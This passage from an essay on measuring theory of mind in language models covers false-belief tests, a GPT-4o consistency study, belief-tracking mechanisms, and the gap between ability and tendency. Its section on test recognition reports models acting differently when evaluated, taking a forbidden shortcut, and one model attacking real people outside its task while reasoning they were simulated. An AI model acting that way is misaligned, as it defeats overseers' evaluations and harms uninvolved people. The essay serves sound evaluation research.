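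Bob then wears one of the bands while Alice silently moves his keys in front of him, and he takes it off before he wants the keys. D is how often Alice tells him about the move when he wore the grey band, minus how often she tells him when he wore the white one. If the program assigns the colours at random in each run, associations with grey or white from the model's training data cannot produce a consistent difference.

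Alice might still pass by following a crude rule that people in grey bands need help. To check this, the experimenter could add a green band that blocks speech instead of silent events. In some runs, Alice would move the keys while Bob was out and announce it once when he returned. She would then need to tell him again if he was wearing green during the announcement, but not if he was wearing grey. To pass both parts, a model would have to work out which facts a new obstacle hides and apply the answer to someone else. It could perhaps do this with a very general rule, such as "other people miss what I missed in their position", but such a rule is hard to distinguish from understanding what it means not to know something.

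### Does one account of the mind lie behind the answers?

Rules learned case by case may not agree with one another. A theory of mind in the strict sense is a single account of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, so it should give consistent answers across settings. It should also work in both directions, from beliefs and desires to actions and from actions back to beliefs and desires. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o for both properties in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*.

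In the first setting, a man called Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. The prompt gives the real contents, what Jason believes is inside and which fruit he likes, and the model predicts which container he will open. He can't see inside, so the prediction should depend on his beliefs about the contents rather than the contents themselves. Nine combinations of contents, nine of beliefs and three possible preferences make 243 prompts. In the second setting, a film festival, a character chooses between a film starting in 5 minutes and one starting in 90. Genres replace fruit and waiting replaces walking, so each prompt has an exact counterpart in the first setting.

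Within each setting, GPT-4o's predictions best matched a set of rules that weighs beliefs, desires and effort much as people do. But its answers in one setting often predicted its answers in the other poorly. The researchers also told it what the character did and asked it to infer what he believed, what he liked, or both.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between settings | 95% interval |
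|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| Belief | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| Desire | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Belief and desire together | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

A model that treated the two settings alike would score close to 1. GPT-4o could have scored 0.48 for actions and still answered most prompts correctly. Under the rules, Jason should walk to the basket only if he thinks it contains something he likes and the box doesn't. That is true of 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and likes, so "box" is the right answer to 85% of the prompts. If a model correctly chose the distant option in all 36 such prompts about fruit but in only 9 of the 36 about films, and made no other mistakes, its answers would match in 89% of cases, yet the correlation would be 0.47. All its mistakes would be in the cases that matter most here, where what the character believes and wants should outweigh the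 extra effort.

Muchovej and colleagues then checked whether the inferences worked in reverse. If GPT-4o infers that Jason likes oranges from his walk to the basket, it should also predict that Jason will walk to the basket if he likes oranges and has the same beliefs. In both settings, its answers fell short of the near-perfect agreement they required. They conclude that GPT-4o's social skill does not come from an abstract or consistent theory of mind.

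The study is better evidence of inconsistency than of a complete lack of theory. A single coherent theory could count 50 steps as a minor inconvenience and an hour and a half of waiting as a major one, and so predict different choices in the two settings. The researchers suspect that this difference explains why GPT-4o followed the human-like rules less closely at the festival. They don't report the correlation for people, which might not be close to 1 either. They tested only one model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, though they expect others to perform similarly. They took its predictions from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, with no written reasoning first.

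It is also debatable whether theory of mind has to be a theory. Hu and colleagues mention two other ways people might infer mental states. They might imagine what they themselves would decide, or go directly from visible features to a mental state. The definition used here allows an agent to have theory of mind even if its methods are a patchwork. Coherence matters more for predicting how the agent will do in other settings, because a patchwork that works in one setting gives us little reason to expect success in another.

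### A mechanism that tracks beliefs

Studies of models' internal workings give a more favourable picture of one part of the ability, tracking what others believe. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examined two Llama models and a Qwen model as they answered questions about very simple stories. In one, Bob fills an opaque container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. The model then has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that person couldn't have seen what went into it.

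The models seem to number the characters, containers and drinks in order of appearance. When the question is about Carla and her container, the model uses their numbers to find the drink's number, then uses that number to retrieve the word "coffee". The researchers call each of these steps a lookback. If the story states that Bob can observe Carla's actions, another lookback adds information about those actions to the model's representation of Bob's beliefs.

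Researchers copied a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's internal activity from one story into another. In the story that received the activity, the drinks were beer and then coffee, and the right answer was coffee. In the story it came from, the right answer was tea, which came first. When they copied activity from the middle layers, the model's answer changed from coffee to beer. Beer was not the right answer for either story, so the copied activity must have represented something like "the first drink". Activity from later layers carried the word itself, and copying it changed the answer to tea.

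This is good evidence of a systematic method, at least on the 80 stories the researchers used, all of which the model had answered correctly. It wouldn't contradict the results for GPT-4o even if both came from the same model, because a model could keep an accurate record of who believes what without having a consistent account of how beliefs affect what people do. GPT-4o's inferences about belief also carried over between settings better than its other inferences. The lookbacks may not be specific to minds, since linking a person, a container and a drink would be just as useful for remembering who ordered what. Sahin and colleagues' results with photographs and computer code also suggest this.

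The models in these stories answered questions and had no action to choose. To connect the mechanism with action, an experimenter could run the scene with the keys in an open model, without asking what Bob believes. Let T₁ be the rate at which Alice tells Bob about the keys when he missed the move, and T₂ the rate when he saw it. The experimenter would then run the first version again, replacing the activity that represents Bob's knowledge with the same activity from the second version. If T₁* is the new rate, the share of D that passes through this activity is

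(T₁ − T₁*) / (T₁ − T₂).

With the made-up rates of 80% and 30% used earlier, a fall from 80% to 35% would be 45 points out of a possible 50, or 90%. To make sure the change is specific to Bob's knowledge, the experimenter should check that Alice still gives the right location of the keys, and that replacing the activity for an uninvolved third person doesn't change her choice. The same activity should also affect her choice when Bob is ignorant for another reason, such as a wristband or a misleading message. If it does, it would be the single inner state that Whiten wanted to find in apes.

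The method is harder to apply to a whole Concordia agent, because separate calls to the model share only text. If a component has already written "Bob doesn't know about the keys", changing the model's internal activity in the next call may have little effect unless the experimenter also changes that sentence.

### The model, the agent and the character

Alice's success could also be credited to the bare model (the trained network), the agent (that model together with its memory and other components) or the character, Alice. Vezhnevets and colleagues designed Concordia agents to choose actions by answering three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what would such a person do? Alice's action is therefore the model's estimate of what someone like Alice would do, which may differ from what the model would do without a role.

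A low D can then reflect good acting. If Alice is described as absent-minded and preoccupied with her own affairs, a skilled model might have her forget to tell Bob. To convincingly play a three-year-old who fails the Sally-and-Anne test, a model has to represent both what Sally believes and the mistake a small child would make. An experimenter who scored the child's answers would underrate the model's ability.

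The agent can also succeed where the bare model would fail, if a component performs the first of Wagner and colleagues' two steps. To support a claim about the model, the experimenter should remove any component that mentions other people's minds and test several plain characters to see whether D depends on which one the model plays. To support a claim about the agent, the experimenter should measure the gain from adding a component while keeping the model and character the same. A result from one character and one set of components leaves all three possibilities open.

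Asking Alice why she told Bob doesn't show whether she acted on what he believed. Vezhnevets and colleagues describe split-brain patients, in whom surgery has disconnected the two halves of the brain. When researchers prompt an action through the half that doesn't control speech, the patients confidently make up a reason for it. Alice could likewise plausibly say "I told him because he hadn't seen me move them", whatever led to her choice.

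### When the model recognises the test

Models are increasingly likely to notice that they are in an experiment. The UK's AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) on 2 December. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-deployment tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

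A model can consider that it might be being tested without acting differently as a result. Anthropic's audit of the model linked its awareness of being tested to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

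In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective of the evaluation, rather than a wrong one, substantially raised or lowered its success.

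A small, tentative experiment seems to conflict with this finding. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. The rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. But the line described the task as part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour", which also reveals some of the objective, so the two findings may be compatible.

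False-belief scenes are especially easy to recognise as tests, because the plot alone gives away the objective. Someone leaves, an object moves and the person comes back. A model that recognises this pattern has a cue to consider what the person missed, and it may do so more reliably than it would in ordinary work. Matched pairs don't remove the problem, because both versions look like a test and a model that recognises it can still act correctly in each.

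An experimenter could estimate the effect by hiding the same comparison in a routine task. Suppose an office assistant has to write to a colleague about tomorrow's meeting, which an earlier email moved to another room. The colleague received that email in only one of two versions of the task, and D is the difference between the versions in how often the assistant mentions the new room. If D were 60 points in the flat and 20 in the office, we would suspect that the flat had prompted the model to think about beliefs, though the office task might simply be harder. Adding the line "this tests whether you consider what others know" to both scenarios would help separate these explanations, because recognition could not account for any difference that remained.

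Models can also mistake reality for a simulation. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reproduced the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. This resembles the gap between reporting what others believe and acting on it, except that it concerns other people's interests. These findings are a reason not to assume that a model that takes good account of a simulated Bob will do the same for a real colleague.

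### Ability and tendency

These results make it important to separate what a model can do from what it usually does. GPT-5's success in Slater and colleagues' world, for example, shows an ability but not a tendency. For a model's ability, the best result under any fair set of instructions is the most informative, while for its tendency we need the average over the situations it actually meets:

tendency = w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + … ,

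where each D comes from one kind of situation and each w is that situation's share of real use. Suppose D is 80 points when the instructions mention what others know and 20 when they don't. If only 5% of real requests mention it, the tendency is 0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 20 = 23 points, even though the model is capable of 80.

Whether we need to know a model's ability or its tendency depends on the purpose. The 80 is the relevant figure for someone worried about manipulation, since a user could ask the model to manipulate people or the model could acquire a goal that calls for it. The 23 is the relevant figure for someone choosing an assistant to coordinate a team. A failure is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because better instructions might bring it out, but it can be good evidence about a tendency if the situation is typical. The values of w are hard to estimate because an experimenter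 can choose which scenes to simulate but not how often people will meet them.

### Claims about people

Researchers often build these simulations to learn about human society, which requires a different kind of evidence. Vezhnevets and colleagues rank seeing a simulated effect in everyday life as the best evidence that it is real, followed by controlled experiments, then observational data, and finally agreement with earlier theory. They add that a simulation used only to choose which pilot study to run can rely on weaker evidence than one used to guide policy.

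The highest standard for these simulations is to predict new data that could not have influenced the model or the simulation's design. Reproducing a published experiment does not meet this standard, because the paper may have been in the model's training text. Cross and colleagues reproduced findings from 2014 and 2016, both probably in GPT-4o's training text. They also made predictions about private punishment and about talking before each round, which are more valuable because researchers could still test them on people.

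Vezhnevets and colleagues also recommend varying details that shouldn't affect the result, and comparing one simulation with another, which is easier than showing that either is trustworthy. Even with these checks, a model may reproduce stereotypes of a group instead of its members' real experience, and nobody knows how to validate a simulation of one particular person.

Two years later, practice had not caught up with this advice. In their 2025 review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg found that many studies relied entirely on whether the simulated behaviour seemed believable. They judged that even the most rigorous validation did not adequately show that the simulations matched the systems they were meant to represent. They also argued that language models may make the old problems of social simulation worse, partly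 because it is hard to see why the agents act as they do. Believability is a particularly poor standard for language models because they are good at producing text that sounds human.

Better theory of mind can make a model a worse stand-in for people. In Trott and Bergen's passages, people's D was less than half of the maximum of 100 points. A model that reached the maximum would use the speaker's knowledge perfectly, but a simulated town of such listeners would have far fewer misunderstandings than a real one.
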